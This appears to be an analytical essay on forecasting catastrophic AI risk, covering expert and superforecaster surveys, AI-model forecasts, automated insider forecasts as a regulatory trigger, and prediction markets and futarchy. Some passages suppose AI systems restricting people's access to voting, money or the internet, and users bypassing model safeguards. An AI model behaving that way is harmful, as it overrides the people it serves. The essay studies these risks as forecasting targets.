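The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions on topics such as AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for reasons that helped others forecast better.

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer those predictions were. The idea is that predicting the conclusions of careful people requires careful thought, but the method also rewards participants for knowing their peers.

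Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to spend resources reaching them. Those who gave high estimates argued that there are many possible methods, such as engineered pathogens, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Both arguments are hard to test in advance.

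Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views instead of weighing evidence methodically. Looking for confirmation carries little risk when nobody will learn the answer for decades. In support, the paper notes that the people most convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

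Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results had more practical explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting most of their reasoning in the meantime. They also recalled feeling no connection to their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Since everyone took part under the same rules, the tournament can't show whether a better format would have changed more minds. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for an eight-week debate.

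Part of the disagreement was about whether advanced AI would arrive at all. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and the median AI expert at 2%, a ninefold gap. The institute then asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The medians for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, only about a twofold gap. The comparison is approximate because the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction.

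Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates than the rest. In the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This is only weak support for the lower estimates, because the top fifth included just five AI experts. Superforecasters also scored highly because they predicted other superforecasters well, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

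### How 38 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

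Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, so forecasters could score well by predicting little change. Scores on these questions are weak evidence of who can foresee an unprecedented change, which is the skill needed to forecast extinction.

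Four of the resolved questions were about rapid AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
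| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, superforecasters by more. Each of the four results favours the experts' view by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.7. These factors would multiply to about 65 if the results were independent, but all four depend on general improvement in AI models, so the combined evidence is much weaker.

The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air by more than superforecasters did. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made their AI forecasts more accurate in these years without making them better judges of danger.

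The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate depended on both how fast AI would advance and what advanced AI would do. Doubt that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time was one of the main arguments for low estimates, and the resolved questions count against that doubt. Someone who now considers AGI by 2070 very likely should start from the superforecasters' conditional estimate of 1%, which is more than four times what the same people had said without the assumption. Events since 2022 give much less reason to move from 1% to the experts' 6%, because that gap reflects disagreement about what AGI would do.

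Accuracy on the 38 questions also doesn't show a funder whose long-run forecasts to trust. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including AI. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

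### A monthly panel

Since June 2025, the institute has also surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons.

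Unlike most organisers, Murphy and colleagues could measure how their respondents differed from the people they had invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with available resources, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups barely changed the results. This is reassuring, but weighting corrects only for traits that the team recorded. It would not correct the results if economists who find AI exciting were more likely to reply.

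The panel's questions about numbers ask for a range as well as a best guess. Murphy and colleagues could therefore divide the spread of forecasts into two parts:

Total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

Across the questions that allowed this, each part made up about half. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Recruiting more experts would estimate the median more precisely, but it would not make any of them more certain.

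Like the tournament's forecasters, the panel underestimated AI progress. In 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 75% by 2030. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, models had reached 94% by September 2026.

Because the panel is permanent, the Forecasting Research Institute can ask the same people the same question again, so a change in their answers can't come from a change in wording. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time it did this, in 2026, with a question about AI's impact on society by 2040.

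### A share of votes reported as a probability

The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI systems write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompete any human software engineer. The first version of the paper reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and a 28% chance to slow progress.

The survey had instead asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a critique from November 2025, pointed out the difference using the example of an Icelandic volcano.

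Suppose you are 51% sure that a volcano will erupt by 2050, and someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. Practically all of them will say so if it erupts, and none will if it doesn't. It is unclear what you should answer, because you don't expect 51% of them to say yes in either case.

When forecasters predict a share, their best answer depends on how they are scored. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 51% chance that the true share is 100% and a 49% chance that it is 0%. If the penalty is the absolute gap between the answer and the true share, answering 100% gives an average penalty of 49 points and answering 51% gives about 50, so the best answer is 100%. A forecaster who puts the chance of 100% at 49% should answer 0%, so a two-point difference in belief produces a hundred-point difference in the answers. If the penalty is the squared gap,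 the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities, which is 51% for the first forecaster.

The panel uses squared error, so a respondent who worked all this out would report the expected share. Even that is not the probability of rapid progress, because panellists in 2030 may disagree about what happened. Let *p* be an expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share who will choose it if progress is not. The expected share is

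*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

An expert who answers 23% believes the chance of rapid progress is about 12% if they expect *a* = 80% and *b* = 15%, but about 33% if they expect *a* = 60% and *b* = 5%. Without knowing *a* and *b*, a reader can't work out the probability from the share. Some respondents probably misread the question and gave their own probability instead of the share, so the published 23% probably mixes the two.

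The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors had defended the original question on the critic's page, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. The institute could not reward accurate answers without a countable result.

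That is a good reason to ask about votes, but the survey could also have collected each expert's own probability and scored only the prediction of the vote. A government that wants to prepare for rapid progress needs those probabilities.

The critic also objected that even the "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress, so it might anchor people on fast change. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario could only choose "slow" as the nearest match, and the original report didn't mention this either.

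### One in five, or 15%?

In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened its report on the Delphi study of 24 risks with a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that "could kill millions". The figure comes from the two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe by 2030, 21.5% and 21.0%. The article gave the study's wider definition of a catastrophe only further down.

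The expert panel's 62% looks much higher, but it covers the period up to 2050 and a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert also thought that, if such an event happened, there was an even chance that it would be by 2035. The institute adds that experts gave a one-in-four chance of an event by 2031. If that figure also assumes that the event happens at some point before 2050, the chance of one by 2031 is

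0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 15%

The result is rough because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the products. If the one-in-four figure isn't conditional on the assumption, the chance is 25%.

On the first reading, the two results conflict. The panel's event required only 50 deaths, where the Delphi experts' catastrophe required a million, and the financial threshold was $100 billion for both. The panel's event could also come from any kind of AI risk, so it should be at least as likely as a catastrophe from just one. Yet the Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from a single risk above 20%, and the panel put the chance of its event from all risks together at about 15%.

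Some of the difference must come from definitions. The panel asked about an event, while the Delphi experts rated all the harm from a risk over five years, and some of them added up ordinary losses. For example, the panel's median expert expected that, even with slow AI progress, Americans would report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI caused 60% of that, the losses would pass the Delphi threshold without any single event that the panel would count. The Delphi scale also included harms to democracy and human rights that have no price or death toll.

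The two studies also asked different people. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form where people nominated themselves, and they acknowledge that volunteers for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

Comparing the panel with the 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much recruitment matters, since both asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity. The tournament's AI experts gave 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The panel's experts gave 2% and 5% in 2026, even though AI had advanced faster than expected in the meantime. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, whereas weighting reduced people with ties to the movement to about an eighth of the panel. If the Delphi experts and the panel were recruited in similarly different ways, that could account for a factor of two or more in their estimates,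 although the tournament and the panel also differed in their procedures.

Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues reported means, while the panel reported medians. If eight experts say 5% and two say 80%, the mean is 20% and the median is 5%. On the Delphi's five-level scale, someone with no idea what to expect might give 20 of the 100 points to each level, which is almost exactly the average for the top two risks. Experts may not have answered this way, but ignorance and serious alarm could produce the same figure.

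Researchers could measure these causes separately. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians. The institute could randomly assign half its panel to the Delphi definition of a catastrophe and half to its own. Within each half, it could ask some people for a single probability and others to spread points across five levels. Putting the same question to the Delphi experts would show how much the choice of experts matters. Until someone does this, a government should quote each figure with its definition.

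### Forecasts that could guide a decision

A funder with $10 million can't do much with only a probability of disaster. Forecasts are more useful when they also show what evidence or actions would change that probability.

McCaslin and colleagues asked each of their 24 interviewees for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. They turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen.

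The team used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their belief. An event matters most if it is both revealing and reasonably likely. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%. Event A has a 10% chance and would raise the estimate to 5%, while its absence would lower it to about 0.56%. The average movement is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.44, or about 0.8 percentage points. Event B would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance, so the average movement is about 0.1 points. The team used a more elaborate formula, but the trade-off is the same.

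Nine of the 13 questions tested from the interviews were more informative than all ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Popular questions are often interesting for their own sake, so this result isn't a criticism of the websites, but a funder who wants to know which way the risk is heading should not rely on the questions that attract the most forecasters.

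The results come from only eight people, all fairly sceptical about AI risk, who predicted how their own minds would change. The 2022 tournament gives reason to doubt such predictions, because months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. Informative questions may also resolve too late to be useful. The highest-scoring question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, and a funder would want to act before learning the answer. The second-ranked question, whether an AI system will restrict people's access to voting, money or the internet by 2030, could give an earlier warning.

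*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study of biological weapons, came closer to estimating the effect of an action. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, participants forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then forecast how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities, and if governments or companies introduced certain safeguards.

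The post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met set benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The increase of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. If a $10 million safeguard removed a tenth of the increase for one year, it would prevent at least 120 expected deaths, at a cost of at most about $83,000 each. The tenth is invented, but experts could estimate the real figure by forecasting the risk with and without the safeguard. The funder could then compare the safeguard with other uses of the money.

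The panel's survey of May and June 2026 compared futures instead of safeguards. Experts gave these chances that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. If progress is rapid, experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

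The table shows a fivefold difference in risk between rapid and slow AI progress. This is not a forecast of the effect of slowing AI, because the two worlds may differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries in the rapid one. Progress could also be slow because research got harder, in which case nobody would have chosen a slowdown or faced its political consequences. To learn what a slowdown would achieve, the institute would have to describe a specific policy and ask for the risk with and without it.

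A slowdown also has drawbacks, and the panel has forecast some of the benefits of faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected large gains in health and income from AI. But they expected average life satisfaction worldwide to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whether progress was slow or rapid. A government could use both sets of forecasts, but it would still have to make a value judgment about how many years of better medicine to give up for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

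The 2026 survey also asked about policy, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The precise wording makes the question possible to score, but an official who wants to know whether governments will intervene at all would learn more from a broader question.

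### Forecasts by AI models

Asking hundreds of people about every combination of policy and outcome would be slow and expensive. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts. The models run every week, search the web, and give probabilities with short reasons and their main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

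At launch, the dashboard reported the median answer from four models (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the models' answers with the human experts' answers to a similar question.

| AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AI models | Panel's experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
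| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the dashboard's figure depends heavily on which models it includes. Each model also forecast the best score any AI system would have on an index of general capabilities six months later. When the models assumed a score at the high end of their expectations, their estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

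In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy, and this is the best argument for trusting these forecasts. But accuracy on questions that resolve soon is weak evidence of accuracy about 2050. Among the people in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk, and there is no obvious reason to expect models to differ. Models that search the web may also find the human experts' figures, so their forecasts are not fully independent.

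Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a disaster if a government doesn't adopt a safeguard. If the government adopts it, nobody will ever learn whether 5% was a good estimate. No one appears to have published a test of AI models' accuracy on conditional questions, so the models' ForecastBench results justify trying them on such questions but not yet relying on them.

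The rules of probability provide a partial check on conditional forecasts. Suppose an AI model gives a 0.47% chance of catastrophe overall and treats higher and lower AI capabilities as equally likely. If the risk with higher capabilities is 1.42 times the overall figure, the risk with lower capabilities must be 0.58 times that figure, because the two must average to the overall risk. Any other answer is inconsistent and gives readers good reason to ignore the conditional figures, though a consistent forecast can still be inaccurate. AI models suit this kind of test because they can answer hundreds of related questions without getting tired.

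*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving such forecasts legal force. A government or outside agency would build forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each model would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters, over periods from one month to a year, if a company went ahead with its plans. High estimates would trigger regulation, so regulators could act without waiting for tests to reveal a dangerous ability.

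The trigger would also keep regulators from collecting the evidence needed to judge it. If they blocked every release that the forecasting models rated dangerous, they would see outcomes only for releases rated safe, so they could discover missed dangers but not false alarms. Regulators could get around this by also asking about small harms that they were prepared to risk, such as whether users would bypass an AI model's safeguards within a month of release. They could allow those releases whatever the forecast, and score the forecasting models on the results before using them in decisions about larger dangers.

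## Prediction markets and markets on policies

In a prediction market, people who forecast badly lose money to people who forecast well, so nobody has to score the forecasters. This works only if the outcome is known while the winners can still collect, which won't be the case for many questions about advanced AI.

### How a price comes to stand for a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Congress requires safety tests of AI models this year, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% can pay 70 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if there is no such law, and this pushes the first contract's price down. The price settles when no trader expects enough profit to keep trading.

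A prediction market's price depends on how much money each trader has. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites a proof that, under a common assumption about how people treat risk, the price equals the traders' average belief weighted by their budgets. If a trader with $900 believes 20% and one with $100 believes 60%, the price is 24 cents. Good forecasters gain money and therefore influence, but a trader who starts out rich can also have a lot of influence while being wrong.

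Fees also leave some errors uncorrected. A calculation in the discussion of *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities* uses the fees of the exchange PredictIt, 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. Someone who paid 98 cents for a contract that was certain to pay $1, then withdrew the money, would lose about 3 cents. Nobody would pay more than about 94 cents for that contract, so a contract on an impossible event could keep trading at 5 or 6 cents.

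Prices are also less reliable in thin markets, where few people trade, because the possible profit is too small to justify the work of finding errors. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) describes weekly COVID-19 questions that the exchange Kalshi launched in 2021 and that attracted about $8,000 each. Shortly before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a particular week, and cases did pass that number.

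Informed traders also need someone to win money from. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, lists three possible sources: naive gamblers, people who use the market as insurance, and "info buyers", who subsidise trading because they want the forecast. Questions about AI policy attract few gamblers, so a funder who wanted an accurate forecast would probably have to subsidise the trading. Buterin points out that the funder would then pay for information that everyone else gets free.

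### The record so far

Prediction markets forecast elections well just before they happen. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* reports an average Brier score of 0.08 for election contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket one day before the vote, about as good as always giving the actual result a 72% chance. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that markets forecast the 2024 presidential race better than every model based on polls. But on control of the House, a trader who followed the polling site FiveThirtyEight would have earned 32 cents per dollar by betting against Kalshi's prices. Kalshi's markets on single House districts, which ran for only six days and drew little money, were also less accurate.

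Prediction markets with more trading are not always more accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) ranks PredictIt, where traders faced tight limits on their bets, as more accurate in the 2024 elections than Kalshi (78%) or Polymarket (67%), which had far more trading. Asterisk analyzed thousands of potentially useful markets and found that those with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship between trading and accuracy for shorter ones.

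A price can also be informative without being the right probability. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, using the equation

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the price and *P* is how often events at that price happened. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices match frequencies. For political contracts on Kalshi, *b* was 1.83 about a week before the outcome and 1.73 more than a month before, so prices were too close to 50%. With *a* set to 0, a price of 70 cents a week ahead meant a chance of about 83%, and a price of 10 cents more than a month ahead meant about 2%. A government that read the 10-cent price as a 10% chance would overestimate the risk about fivefold.

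The record on AI is much shorter. Asterisk counted only dozens of AI markets on the two exchanges, with $25 million in trading, mostly about which company would have the top-ranked model on a given date. No published study appears to score them separately, but some individual forecasts have resolved. In January 2026, Polymarket's prices implied that Anthropic would probably not go public that year, as the blogger Scott Alexander noted at the time in *Mantic Monday*, his column on Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic went public in November. Traders did better on its value. Early in 2026 they gave an 83% chance that it would reach $500 billion that year, and the Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

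Two outcomes are too few to establish how accurate the markets are on AI, but other formats have produced similar errors. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. AI has since solved one.

### Why prices fail for catastrophes

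Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and it trades at 5 cents when the true chance is 10%. A buyer would double their money on average, but over 74 years that is only 0.94% a year. In a savings account paying 4%, the same 5 cents would grow to about 91 cents. So even a trader who knew the true chance would have no financial reason to buy the contract and push its price up.

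Prices that are too high also persist. According to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), traders on Manifold, a site that uses play money, once put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 at 30%. A trader who was sure of survival could have paid 70 cents to bet against it and collected $1 after more than six years, a return of just under 6% a year. They could hope to earn more on questions settled within weeks.

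Similar gaps have appeared where people bet real money. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* examines a site where people bet on the distant future and the winnings go to charity. It identifies about 41 open bets that looked worth taking, even after allowing for what the money could earn elsewhere.

Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket since September 2025. Maresca tested this policy in 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2. The traders had the same information whether the event was four days or two years away.

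| Time until the outcome | Interest on positions | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Four days | No | 74.9% |
| Two years | No | 16.9% |
| Two years | Yes | 61.6% |

The longer wait added about 0.7 percentage points to the pricing error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Earlier research on real trades found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run, so the simulation may understate the problem. Language models may also be more rational than people, and a two-year wait is much shorter than 74 years. If the 5-cent contract paid 4% interest on its value, its expected return would be about 5% a year, barely more than a savings account, and there would be a 90% chance that the contract itself paid nothing.

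Interest cannot help with bets on extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. *Prediction Markets are Somewhat Overrated Within EA* concludes that prices will lean towards survival, but they may not even depend on the risk. A person who bets against extinction by 2100 collects $1 in every future in which they or their heirs could spend it, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. At 4% interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today, so nobody would pay more than that for the bet on survival. The extinction contract could therefore trade at any price up to about 94 cents without giving anyone a reason to bet against it and wait. Nobody would buy the contract to hold, and although someone might buy it to resell, they would be forecasting what other traders will pay rather than the risk of extinction.

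### Replacing the outcome

Organisers can instead run markets on early signs that will be visible within a few years. Manifold has a market built on the questions that McCaslin and colleagues developed. Its traders put the chance of extinction from AI at 13% or more if AI systems restrict people's access to voting, money or the internet by 2030, and at 8% or less if they do not. Traders can collect winnings on whether the sign appears, but the estimated link between the sign and extinction still depends on bets on extinction, which nobody could collect.

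Forecasting questions that resolve soon also do little to settle disagreement about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptical and concerned forecasters differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe. They expected the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

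A second repair is to pay forecasters for agreeing with one another, as the 2022 tournament did with reciprocal scoring. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes. In the main test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. Some received no reward for accuracy, some were paid according to the outcomes, and others were paid for predicting what a team of superforecasters would say. Those paid for predicting the superforecasters' answers were significantly more accurate than those who received no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as those paid according to the outcomes.

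But the superforecasters in that test were scored against real outcomes, so predicting their forecasts was a good substitute for predicting the truth. On a question about 2100, the two groups could be scored only against each other's forecasts. Lehmann also describes an experiment with a related scheme where players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while people paid a flat fee told the truth more often. That game was simple and repeated, which made cheating easy, but Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these schemes for policy.

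*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that settles on its own final forecast. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. When it closes, everyone except the last few participants is paid according to how close their forecast was to the final one. Later participants have seen more information, so the final forecast should be a reasonable stand-in for the truth. The paper shows that honesty is close to the best strategy if everyone else is honest. This result doesn't rule out everyone converging on a familiar number, such as the 5% that recurs in surveys of AI researchers.

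Lehmann found no experiment on self-resolving markets. In one project, organisers settled a market on its last prices because the studies it covered were running late, and no participant objected. But the participants had expected real outcomes to count when they traded, so this isn't evidence of how they would have traded had they known the market would settle on its last prices.

### Hanson's proposal

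Under futarchy, Hanson's scheme for governing by markets, a government adopts a policy if traders price welfare higher with the policy than without it. A company's board could use the same method, with share price in place of welfare, to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive.

A contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens, and refunds the buyer if a law fails, should trade at the probability of disaster given that the law passes. When comparing two policies this way, the government would prefer the one with the lower price. But that price may differ from the probability of disaster if the government were to pass the law. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, compares this with vitamin D. People with high levels of it have lower death rates, but largely because they tend to be richer, thinner and healthier to begin with.

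An AI safety law could look harmful for the same reason. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and legislators are more likely to pass the law if AI is dangerous.

| | AI is dangerous (30%) | AI is not dangerous (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of disaster without the law | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of disaster with the law | 10% | 0.5% |

The law halves the risk in both cases. Its overall chance of passing is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%, and the two fair prices are:

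- With the law: (0.24 × 10% + 0.07 × 0.5%) / 0.31 = 7.9%
- Without the law: (0.06 × 20% + 0.63 × 1%) / 0.69 = 2.7%

A government that followed the prices would reject the law, because disaster appears three times as likely with it. The prices are correct as conditional probabilities, because AI is probably dangerous if the law passes (24 chances out of 31) and probably isn't if it fails. But the law itself halves the risk. Passing it whatever the facts gives a risk of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 3.35%, compared with 6.7% for never passing it.

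*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how a Manifold user tested one of Dynomight's thought experiments, and traders bid up the worse of two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it would always land tails. Traders would learn which a day before the market closed. The organiser would then flip whichever coin had the higher price and refund all bets on the other. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and its buyers would get their money back, so they risked almost nothing. They bid B up to about 90%.

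### Defenders' replies

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but says the problem is avoidable. It arises when new information appears after traders set a price, and the decision then responds to that information. He proposes announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and using the prices at that time. If the government may want to act later, it can add "wait" as a third option each time. In the coin experiment, the prices were sound by the time the market closed.

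In the example of the safety law, this works if traders know by the day of the vote whether AI is dangerous. If it is, they would price the risk at 10% with the law and 20% without it. If it isn't, they would price it at 0.5% and 1%. The prices favour the law in both cases. The method fails if legislators have seen a secret briefing, because traders would then learn something new from the vote. Hanson would therefore let insiders trade. But the people who know most about dangerous AI systems work for governments and AI companies, which have reasons to stop them from trading. Asterisk reports that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets.

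Random decisions remove the bias completely. If a coin toss decided whether the law passed, traders would learn nothing about the danger from its passing, and the prices would be 3.35% and 6.7%. A legislature is unlikely to decide AI safety laws this way. It could promise to toss a coin in only one in 20 votes and cancel the bets on the rest, but a bet on the law would then count one time in 40, because the law would pass in half of the coin tosses. A trader who spotted an error of 3 cents would expect to gain less than a tenth of a cent per contract by correcting it. Funders could use random decisions more easily, by drawing lots among grant proposals that they rate about equally.

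Alexander suggested another fix in January 2026. Alongside the two conditional markets, the organiser would open two more, in which traders predict the conditional prices on the eve of the decision. If everyone will know by then whether AI is dangerous, today's forecast of the price with the law is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.5%, or 3.35%, and the forecast without it is 6.7%. Comparing the two gives the law's true effect. As Alexander acknowledges, the bias would return if the decision were influenced by facts that traders still don't know on the eve. The scheme also needs four markets where Hanson's needs two, and finding traders for even one is hard.

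The problem also affects forecasts that involve no trading. Under Abaluck's proposal, AI models would estimate the chance of a disaster if a company releases a new system. If companies release only systems they privately believe are safe, the estimate may be low, and it won't show what would happen if a regulator's approval led a company to release a system it had doubts about.

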